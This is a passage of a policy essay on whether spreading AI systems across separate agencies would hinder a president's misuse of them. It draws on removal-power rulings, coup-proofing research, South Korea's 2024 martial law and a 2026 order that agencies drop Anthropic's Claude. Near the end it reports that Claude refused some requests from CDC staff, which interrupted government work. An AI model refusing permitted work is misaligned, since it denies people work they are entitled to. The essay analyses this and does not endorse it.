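Supporters of the unitary executive think presidential control protects the public from officials whom nobody elected. Roberts relied on Alexander Hamilton, who argued in *The Federalist* that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility," because each can blame the others. With one president in charge, voters know whom to hold responsible and can elect someone else. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which supports the ruling, complains that FTC commissioners could make policy, bring cases and decide them with no meaningful check.

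Roberts also denied that independent agencies were ever free of politics. He argued that an agency that does not depend on the president tends to depend more on Congress. He quoted Kagan's 2001 article in support, although she had joined the dissent.

This defense has some force when a subordinate misuses AI. Suppose that each of ten agency heads has an independent 5% chance of turning the agency's systems against personal enemies. The chance that at least one does so is about 40%, and a president who can dismiss the offender immediately may prevent much of the harm. However, as Sotomayor points out, the old rules already let a president remove a commissioner for malfeasance. This misuse would surely qualify, so the president mainly gains the ability to act faster.

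Accountability to voters is a weaker protection when the president is the one misusing the systems. Voters can respond only if they learn about the misuse and a fair election follows. A president in a second term cannot run again, and one attempting an executive coup may be trying to avoid losing power. Hamilton also praised a single executive for its "secrecy" and "dispatch." Both are useful in an emergency, but they would also help a president misuse ten agencies' AI before anyone could object.

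### Where the president's command ends

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in her post while she challenged her removal in court. The central bank's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause," according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was removing Cook, whose term runs to 2038, because of allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The majority ruled for her because he had not given her adequate notice or a chance to respond. *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case* (Lucas, 2026) reports that Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three justices appointed by Democrats.

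According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the decision upheld the constitutionality of protecting governors from removal without cause. The Court reasoned that the early Banks of the United States had also operated largely outside presidential control. Sotomayor agreed with the result but did not see why the same reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. The protection has limits. The majority did not define "cause," so a president could give a governor notice and a hearing and then try again to remove that governor, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out. Executive Order 14215 exempts monetary policy but applies to the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks.

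Divided authority is different from technical fragmentation, as the Federal Reserve shows. If the Federal Reserve and the Treasury used the same AI model on the same company's computers, an intruder might get into both through one flaw. But a presidential order to the Treasury secretary would not bind the Federal Reserve's governors, and the president could not dismiss them for ignoring it.

Congress and the federal courts are further outside the president's reach, because their members run their own offices and the president cannot dismiss them. Congress can also change what the executive agencies can do. The options that the Congressional Research Service lists after *Slaughter* include taking back powers, refusing to confirm nominees, and requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If a five-member commission needed four votes, it could not act after a president had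 fired both members of the other party, which would stop its ordinary work as well as its misuse. Gorsuch adds that a president would probably veto a bill that took power away, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by a simple majority. Courts can declare an order unlawful, but only after someone brings a case, and how well they constrain the president depends on how fast they act.

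State governments are the clearest case of divided authority. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. It held that the federal government may not commandeer state officials by ordering them to administer a federal program. The Court reasoned in part that such a program would undermine the unity of the executive by putting federal law in the hands of thousands of officials whom the president does not control.

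If the president wanted fifty state motor-vehicle agencies to search their license photographs for the donors, the White House would need the states' cooperation. The federal government can attach conditions to money it gives them, and some governors might help without that incentive. But the president could not replace a governor who refused.

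## What research on coups shows about divided forces

Rulers have long divided their armed forces among separate commands, often to prevent a seizure of power. Research on coups is therefore the nearest evidence on whether separate organizations under one superior make capture harder. Most of that research concerns officers who try to overthrow a leader. In December 2024, however, South Korea's president sent soldiers against the legislature, so his case is a better guide to what might constrain a president.

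### Why rulers divide their armies

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups by 1970. But Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still in office in 1999, when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) set out to explain how he, Saddam Hussein and the Saudi royal family had lasted so long.

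Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, describes a coup as a small group taking over a critical part of the state and using it to push the government out of the rest. The group wins if everyone else quickly accepts the new rulers. Quinlivan finds five common elements in coup-proofing, which makes coups harder to carry out. Rulers give the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to them by family, ethnicity or religion. They create an armed force parallel to the regular army, and several security agencies that watch the army and one another. They also encourage professional skill in the regular army, and they fund all of these measures.

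Only the parallel force counts as counterbalancing. In Quinlivan's description, the security agencies around it are separate from one another, and each has its own line of communication to the country's leaders. Ten federal departments with ten AI systems have much the same structure. Saddam and Asad chose this structure to help them stay in power, not to limit what they could do. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) likewise treats counterbalancing as a way for dictators to fragment their own security forces, and examines how they manage it when the army might retaliate.

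Rulers who depend on loyal groups can run short of people. Quinlivan calculates the limit for Syria's Alawites, the religious minority at the center of Asad's regime, who made up about 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have provided 13.7 personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has a little over two uniformed police officers per 1,000, but a government may need as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000 during a violent internal conflict. A large army therefore has to include people from outside the trusted group, who may be less willing to obey a dangerous order. AI that could replace soldiers would reduce the need to recruit these outsiders.

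### What makes counterbalancing work

Nearly half of coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data on many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies and found that attempts are less likely to succeed where leaders counterbalance the military with other security forces.

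De Bruin considers two ways divided forces might hinder a coup. They might make it hard to coordinate, because plotters in the army would also have to win over the commanders of, say, the presidential guard. Or soldiers in the separate force might have a reason to fight the plotters, perhaps because they expect to lose their status if the president falls. She concludes that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist.

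This finding counts against the argument that ten AI systems would be hard to capture because they use different software, passwords and data. Those differences make coordination harder, but De Bruin found that obstacles to coordination matter less than resistance by soldiers. That resistance is more like resistance by each agency's staff, who would need both a reason and the means to resist.

De Bruin (2020) reports in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, however, that counterbalancing can provoke a coup attempt if regular officers resent the new forces enough. Counterbalancing can also raise the risk that an attempt turns into a civil war. If the presidential guard resists a coup that might otherwise have been over in hours, two armed forces are left fighting each other.

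Other researchers find the benefits more limited. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data from the Middle East and North Africa, conclude that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers are attempting it. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the same region from 1950 to 2013 and finds that coups became rarer, but that long-serving leaders still ran a high risk of falling to one. This fits the modest case for separation better than the strong one, since dividing the forces seems to keep a ruler in power longer without removing the danger.

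Naunihal Singh gives a different account of why coups succeed in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghanaian coups. He treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers. Most want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join the side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore try to seize a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won, because officers who believe it will probably stop resisting. If Singh is right, the number of separate commands matters less than what each commander expects the others to do, and one public event can change all their expectations at once.

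### When the leader attempts the coup

These findings are all about attempts against the leader. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* notes that most scholars use a definition proposed by Powell and Thyne (2011), in which the perpetrators belong to the existing elite and the victim is the sitting executive. This definition does not count a president who sends a general to close the legislature as having carried out a coup. Data collected this way can therefore show whether divided forces protect leaders, but not whether they constrain them.

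Researchers have studied executive coups under different names. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, point out that scholars of democracies write about "executive aggrandizement" or "autogolpe," while scholars of autocracies write about "personalization." They propose studying all such expansions of power together. The paper covers leaders who close parliaments and leaders who avoid term limits, and gives Hugo Chávez's Venezuela as an example of a gradual takeover. A president who outstays a term limit with a friendly court's help may never have to give the army an order, so how the army is organized would make little difference.

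None of these works tests whether dividing a country's forces makes a self-coup less likely to succeed. Such a test would have to compare attempts by leaders who had one main army with attempts by leaders who had several rival forces. It would also have to account for the possibility that insecure leaders are more likely both to divide their forces and to attempt a self-coup.

De Bruin's explanation gives some reason to expect a different result when the leader is the plotter. A presidential guard that would lose its privileges if the president fell has a reason to fight a rebellious general, and the same reason to help a president who is trying to stay in power illegally.

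Dividing the forces can also help a leader by providing more forces that might obey. Suppose each force has a 30% chance of obeying an order to close the legislature, a 60% chance of standing aside and a 10% chance of resisting. A leader with a single army succeeds 30% of the time. A leader with five forces that decide independently succeeds if at least one obeys and none resists. The chance that none resists is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Subtracting the chance that all five stand aside, which is 0.6⁵ or about 0.08, leaves a 51% chance of success.

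The result changes if more commanders are ready to resist. If each force has a 30% chance of resisting and a 40% chance of standing aside, the leader succeeds 16% of the time with five forces, compared with 30% with one. These figures are illustrations, like those for hackers and agency heads, but they show the difference between refusing to take part and stopping someone else. A leader can work around forces that refuse by using a more loyal one.

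### South Korea's martial law

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol won the 2022 election by less than one percentage point and never had a majority in the National Assembly. On the night of December 3, 2024, he declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of anti-state activities. South Korean law allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and the constitution lets the Assembly demand that it end. According to Asia Times, self-coups had succeeded in the country in 1972 and 1980.

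Yoon had prepared by putting his own people in charge of the forces he would need. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) reports that he appointed alumni of his former high school to key posts in the military, police, prosecution service and national intelligence. Plans for martial law went back to at least March 2024. That year the defense minister, sometimes joined by Yoon, met secretly with commanders of the units that later took part.

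The operation involved several bodies that did not command one another. The table combines GIGA's account with The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) and *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict removing Yoon from office.

| Body | Its task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| National police | Keep people out of the Assembly | The police chief, whom Yoon called six times, ordered a complete blockade. Some lawmakers climbed the walls |
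| Army Special Warfare Command | Enter the Assembly and remove the lawmakers | Soldiers broke windows and got into the building, but not into the main hall. One brigade commander held back the live ammunition |
| Capital Defense Command | Support the operation in Seoul | A colonel refused three times to let the soldiers' helicopters into the city's airspace |
| Defense Counterintelligence Command | Locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders | Its commander asked the National Intelligence Service to find them. Yoon had also called that agency's first deputy director to request support |
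| Troops at the National Election Commission | Inspect its computers | They secured the building, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems |

Yoon declared martial law at 10:28 p.m., according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law. About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight. Yoon told the special warfare commander to "break down the doors" and drag out the people inside. Meanwhile, the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing to the building and called on citizens to defend it. Crowds gathered and physically confronted the soldiers.

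At 1:02 a.m., 190 lawmakers, including some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law, according to Links' *South Korea*, an account on an activist site. The motion needed 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly, so the soldiers and police would have had to keep out 40 more lawmakers to stop it from passing. Yoon withdrew the order about six hours after announcing it.

### What stopped Yoon

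Observers disagree about how much credit the armed forces deserve for the failure of Yoon's attempt. The Diplomat emphasizes disobedience by individual officers. GIGA gives more credit to citizens and the opposition parties. It notes that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed unlawful orders, and argues that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The Constitutional Court credited both citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army said three days later that it had followed Yoon's orders with surprise and reluctance and would not do so again. By then the attempt had failed, so the army had an obvious reason to distance itself.

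The separation of the commands helped delay the special forces. Their helicopters needed clearance from the Capital Defense Command, and the colonel there refused it because he had no clear account of their mission. The helicopters arrived more than 40 minutes late, a delay equal to more than a quarter of the about 153 minutes between the declaration and the Assembly's vote. A single command might have cleared the flight at once. But the separation mattered only because the colonel was willing to enforce it, and a more compliant officer could have approved the flight almost immediately. He questioned the mission without calling it illegal, so even ordinary insistence on procedure can slow an unlawful plan.

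The National Election Commission is a useful comparison with the Assembly. Both are legally independent of the president, so authority was divided, not just offices. Troops still took control of the commission. The most obvious difference is that lawmakers, staff and thousands of citizens were defending the Assembly. The commission's legal independence did not keep soldiers away from its computers that night, and neither did any separation between those computers and other government systems.

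Law mattered mostly because it gave Yoon's opponents a specific goal. They knew that a majority vote would end martial law, and soldiers could tell when the vote had passed. In Singh's terms, the vote could have changed what each commander expected the others to do. Yoon might have ignored it if he had been confident that the army would keep following him. The rule therefore depended on people to hold the vote and to respect the result.

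A separate force later worked in Yoon's favor. After the Assembly impeached him on December 14, he stayed in his official residence, guarded by hundreds of agents of the Presidential Security Service. When investigators came to arrest him in January, the agents blocked them with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026). The investigators returned with police support and detained him on January 15. Coup-proofing rulers create forces like this to protect themselves from generals, but in this case the agents delayed the enforcement of a court's warrant.

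The courts punished Yoon only after the danger had passed. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on April 4, 2025, four months after he declared martial law. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had illegally mobilized troops and police to take over the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a considerable period, according to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*. Yoon says he was only warning the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. The Seoul High Court plans to rule on his appeal on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

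The first criminal judgment against Yoon to become final was for lesser offenses. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using the security service to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In December an appeals court reduced a separate 30-year sentence to 23 years. That case concerned drone flights over North Korea that Yoon had ordered to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

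Courts have also punished officials who helped him. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports sentences of 15 years for the former prime minister and 30 for the former defense minister. Another appeals court reduced the former justice minister's sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part, reasoning that someone with his career must have known the martial law was unconstitutional. These judgments could make officials elsewhere less willing to follow such an order, particularly if they expect the leader to lose power.

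### How far the comparison extends to AI

Much of the research on coups is about countries whose governments are very different from that of the United States. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin answered a question about President Trump's refusal to accept his election defeat by saying she had never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States. South Korea is a closer match because it has an elected president, a competitive legislature and independent courts. But its National Assembly can end martial law by a simple majority, while a US president can veto a congressional resolution that ends a national emergency.

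The comparison between armed forces and AI systems is even looser. One army unit can physically stop another, but the Department of Veterans Affairs cannot use its AI system to stop the Department of Justice from using a different one. The mutual monitoring that Forethought proposes for suppliers' AI would be a closer parallel, but it would constrain a president only if the people who received a warning could act on it without the president's permission.

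A rival force also has commanders who can refuse an order, while a separate software system may have nobody who can. If the tax agency's audit tool needs an administrator to enter the list of donors and an analyst to open the cases, either of them could refuse, as the colonel did. If the White House could send the list directly to software that opened the cases automatically, no one at the agency would have a chance to refuse, even though the tool would still be separate from every other agency's system.

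Yoon's attempt was also unusually easy to recognize. He announced it on television and sent helicopters to the legislature, so citizens knew where to go and that they had to hurry. The plan against the donors would be harder to recognize, because each audit or benefits review could look routine and the people affected might take months to discover that they were all on the same list.

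## The 2026 order that every agency drop one AI supplier

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agencies had bought Claude through different contracts, ran it on different computers and used it for different work. If this separation slows a president down, the effect should be visible in how long the agencies took to comply. The order is the closest thing yet to a direct test, but it was an easy test for the president because stopping an AI system usually takes less work than repurposing it.

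### The dispute over two limits

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's judgment in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the order to drop it as a supplier. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. The company let the military use Claude for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means attacks that AI carries out without human control.

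In fall 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous attacks, where a mistake could be very serious. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

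The department held that a private company should have no veto over how the armed forces use their software. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war should remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This worry is reasonable for software that troops depend on, because a supplier could misjudge a lawful operation as easily as an unlawful one.

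On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding under a procurement statute that lets the government exclude a supplier's products. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

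Anthropic refused, and Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, a little over an hour before the deadline. He gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to comply and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

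### How the agencies responded

Most civilian entries in the next table come from FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, FedScoop's later survey of how agencies had deployed Claude, and Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, which draws on Reuters. The Defense Department entries come from a legal summary in the National Law Review, Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

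| Agency | Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for other agencies | February 27 | Ended a government-wide offer of Claude for a nominal $1, and said it would remove Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule and its AI testing site |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | February 27 | Told staff it was disabling their Claude accounts |
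| Office of Personnel Management | Shortly after February 27 | Stopped a trial of Claude |
| State | March 2 | Moved its chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | March 2 | Announced that it was ending all use |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | March 2 | Announced that it was ending all use, along with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| International Trade Administration | Early March | Said it no longer used Claude |
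| NASA | Early March | Said it was reviewing its systems and would meet the six-month deadline |
| Defense | Early March | Ordered removal from its systems within 180 days |
| Defense | September 10 | Said it had moved about 90% of classified work to other models |
| Defense | October 5 | Said it had stopped using Anthropic's products |

These are mostly the agencies' own statements, and some of them covered less than they seemed to. HHS stopped using Claude as an office assistant within hours but left open what would happen to software built on it. Three days after the department cut off its staff's accounts, its AI office called the step temporary and said it was waiting for formal guidance. It asked the department's divisions to identify systems that depended on Claude and possible alternatives, but not to change anything yet. Five other departments whose inventories suggested they used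 Claude, including Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, did not answer FedScoop's questions about their plans.

The Defense Department missed its own deadline, and accounts of the delay conflict. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters in September that the department had moved Maven, its main platform for organizing intelligence, to other models "months ago." People familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was still in use around the last week of September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven. Michael had an interest in making the transition look quick, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to say who was right about Maven. By either account, the department was still using Claude somewhere after the end of August. It announced that it had finished the transition 220 days after the president's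 order.

Meanwhile, civilian agencies were starting to buy Claude again. GSA's $1 offer was back in effect by September 17, when *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that Anthropic had extended it to the end of October. On October 27, GSA announced a 40% discount with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*), eight months after Trump had written that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. The week before the announcement, HHS had said it intended to give Anthropic a contract for Claude without competition, according to Nextgov reporting cited in *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

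Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports that the company's government product has about eight times as many weekly users as in February. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it may include users in state and local governments, which the president's order never covered. But it suggests that the order did little lasting damage to Claude's use outside the military.

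### Why some agencies took days and Defense took months

The State Department could switch quickly because it had designed StateChat to work with more than one model. Thousands of employees use the chatbot to summarize, draft and translate, and the department replaced the underlying model without having to give them a new tool. A source there told FedScoop that the order had shown the value of this design.

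HHS had given Claude to all its staff only in December, through GSA's offer. It also had ChatGPT and Gemini, which staff could keep using, its press secretary said, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*. Closing the Claude accounts was inconvenient, but all staff still had an AI assistant.

GSA's role is the clearest example of how a shared purchasing channel can extend a president's reach. GSA answers to the president, but its $1 offer for Claude covered all three branches of government. When GSA ended the offer because of the president's order, Congress and the federal courts lost it too, although the president does not command them. They could presumably still have bought Claude elsewhere at a higher price.

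Shared hosting mostly makes an order like this harder to carry out, because it hides the supplier. Agencies often get Claude through Amazon, Google or Palantir, and may list one of those companies in their inventories without mentioning Anthropic. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury did not mention Claude in its inventory, although about 100 of its engineers were using it. An agency that does not know it is using a product cannot remove it, and may announce full compliance without having achieved it.

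The Defense Department had the hardest job because it had few substitutes and had built Claude into systems it was using in a war. Until shortly before the order, Anthropic was the only AI company with clearance for classified work, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's post. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defense official, told the BBC that the long removal showed that such models are "not just plug and play." The FBI's chief AI officer had said the opposite about her bureau's models, but both could be right because Palantir had integrated Claude deeply into Maven.

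Michael has since called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses several suppliers. Having several should protect the department if one falls behind, but should also make the next order to drop a supplier easier to obey.

### Whether separate buying slowed the order

There is little sign that separate contracts delayed any agency's compliance. One State Department bureau had placed its own $18,960 order with Anthropic that February, but the department said it was taking immediate steps to cancel its Anthropic contracts. By March 2, three days after the order to drop Anthropic, HHS, State, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had all announced that they were ending or suspending their use.

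The long delay occurred inside a single department and is unlikely to reflect resistance from the top, because Hegseth had started the dispute. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other suppliers, so reluctance lower down may have played some part. But the delay is good evidence that technical obstacles can hold up even an agency whose leaders want to comply, which supports the modest version of the case for separation in one respect. However, the delay depended on how deeply one product was built into one department's work, not on how many separate systems the government had.

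Such a delay matters less if the president does not need every agency. In the donor example, a president who had six willing agencies after three days might not care that a seventh needed until October.

These times are not estimates of how long agencies would take to turn their AI to a new purpose. Deep integration makes a product harder to remove, but it may make the product easier to redirect, because the product already has access to the agency's data and the agency's staff already rely on the results. The systems that took longest to comply with this order might therefore be among the quickest to misuse. Maven may have been among the hardest systems to strip of Claude, but pointing it at different people would not have required removing anything, though it might have needed new data. A chatbot is easy to drop but may also be of little use to someone planning large-scale abuse. One official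 told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, could not connect to other software or to an inbox, and that users could not build agents on it.

The order also required something that looked ordinary. Agencies often change software suppliers, and a contracting officer who cancels chatbot licenses has no obvious reason to think it illegal. A federal court later held that the government-wide ban was unlawful, but mainly because of its purpose, which officials would not have seen in their own paperwork. The plan against the donors is similar, since each audit could also look routine. The agencies' quick compliance suggests that officials may carry out their part of an unlawful plan when that part seems normal. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a list of the president's opponents.

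### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A challenge to a designation under one of them has to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Her preliminary injunction covered both the designation before her and the president's order. It stopped the administration from enforcing the wider ban, so civilian agencies could keep using Claude while the case continued, MeriTalk reported. But by then the order was nearly four weeks old, and the fastest agencies had already cut Claude off.

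On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Defense Department could therefore keep excluding Anthropic while the case continued.

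Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, six months after the order. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. She called the government's evidence "slim." The government had backed away from its central claim, that Anthropic could use a back door to access its models after the military had installed them, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its main remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that criticized them.

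Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but she rejected its separation-of-powers claim. She also ruled for the government on certain claims against agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim measures. An agency that waits for guidance before permanently dropping a supplier may therefore be in a better legal position than one that complies immediately.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The two courts reached different results partly because the two laws define supply-chain risk differently, as the National Law Review explains.

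| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, both courts agreed | No, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority |
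| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The case in Washington depended on the meaning of "manipulate." Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list should take its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

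The majority also had to decide whether the department could have done something less drastic. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Such a review takes longer when an agency's AI is scattered across many systems, so in this case fragmentation gave the majority a reason to allow a blanket ban.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. The department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger, which suggested to Lin that officials wanted to punish the company and did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the failed contract talks had caused the exclusion. Lin's reasoning seems stronger on whether officials feared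 sabotage, but the majority did not need to find that they did.

For now, both rulings stand. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and the Defense Department can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

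The permanent injunction probably explains only part of Claude's return to civilian agencies. Lin accepted that the Defense Department may choose any AI supplier, and presumably GSA may too. Forbidding the ban did not require anyone to negotiate a new discount, so at least some officials must have wanted Claude back.

### A supplier's refusal as a brake

The California record suggests that Anthropic's two limits were not a useful safeguard against a president on their own, because they could neither stop a forbidden use nor expose it. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance,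 Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or an admission.

The ordinary commercial version gives the supplier more influence, because its safeguards can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using that version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone at the agency thought the company had acted in bad faith. The incident shows that a model's refusal can interrupt government work that the supplier did not want to stop.

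The D.C. Circuit later treated those refusals as evidence of risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations, so the two sides may have described the same conversation differently. Under the majority's reasoning, it would matter little who was right, because the ability to make a model refuse can be enough to show risk.

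If a limit exists only in a contract, suppliers depend on the government to obey it. They can instead train the limit into the model, where it can work without the government's cooperation, but the majority considers such training a form of manipulation that can justify excluding the supplier. The ruling could reach well beyond AI. The National Law Review notes that the government might call a software company a risk because it can cut off a customer who does not pay, or because it can send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics company could be called a risk for refusing to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

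As Steptoe notes, the statute also lets executive agencies outside the military exclude suppliers. If the tax agency's AI refused to select the president's opponents for audit, the agency could perhaps argue that the supplier had manipulated the product. It would still have to show a genuine national security concern, which would be much harder for tax software than for a system in use during a war.

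One department's ban can also affect other agencies. The ban covers a contractor's work for the Defense Department, but companies often use the same staff and software for all their customers. Some will drop Anthropic entirely to avoid mistakes, according to the National Law Review. A civilian agency that shares a contractor with the Defense Department could then lose Claude without being ordered to stop using it.

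The threat of exclusion may matter more to smaller companies than it did to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon dropped it. Anthropic had told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it could survive that loss. A supplier that depends on government work might accept any terms the government offered.

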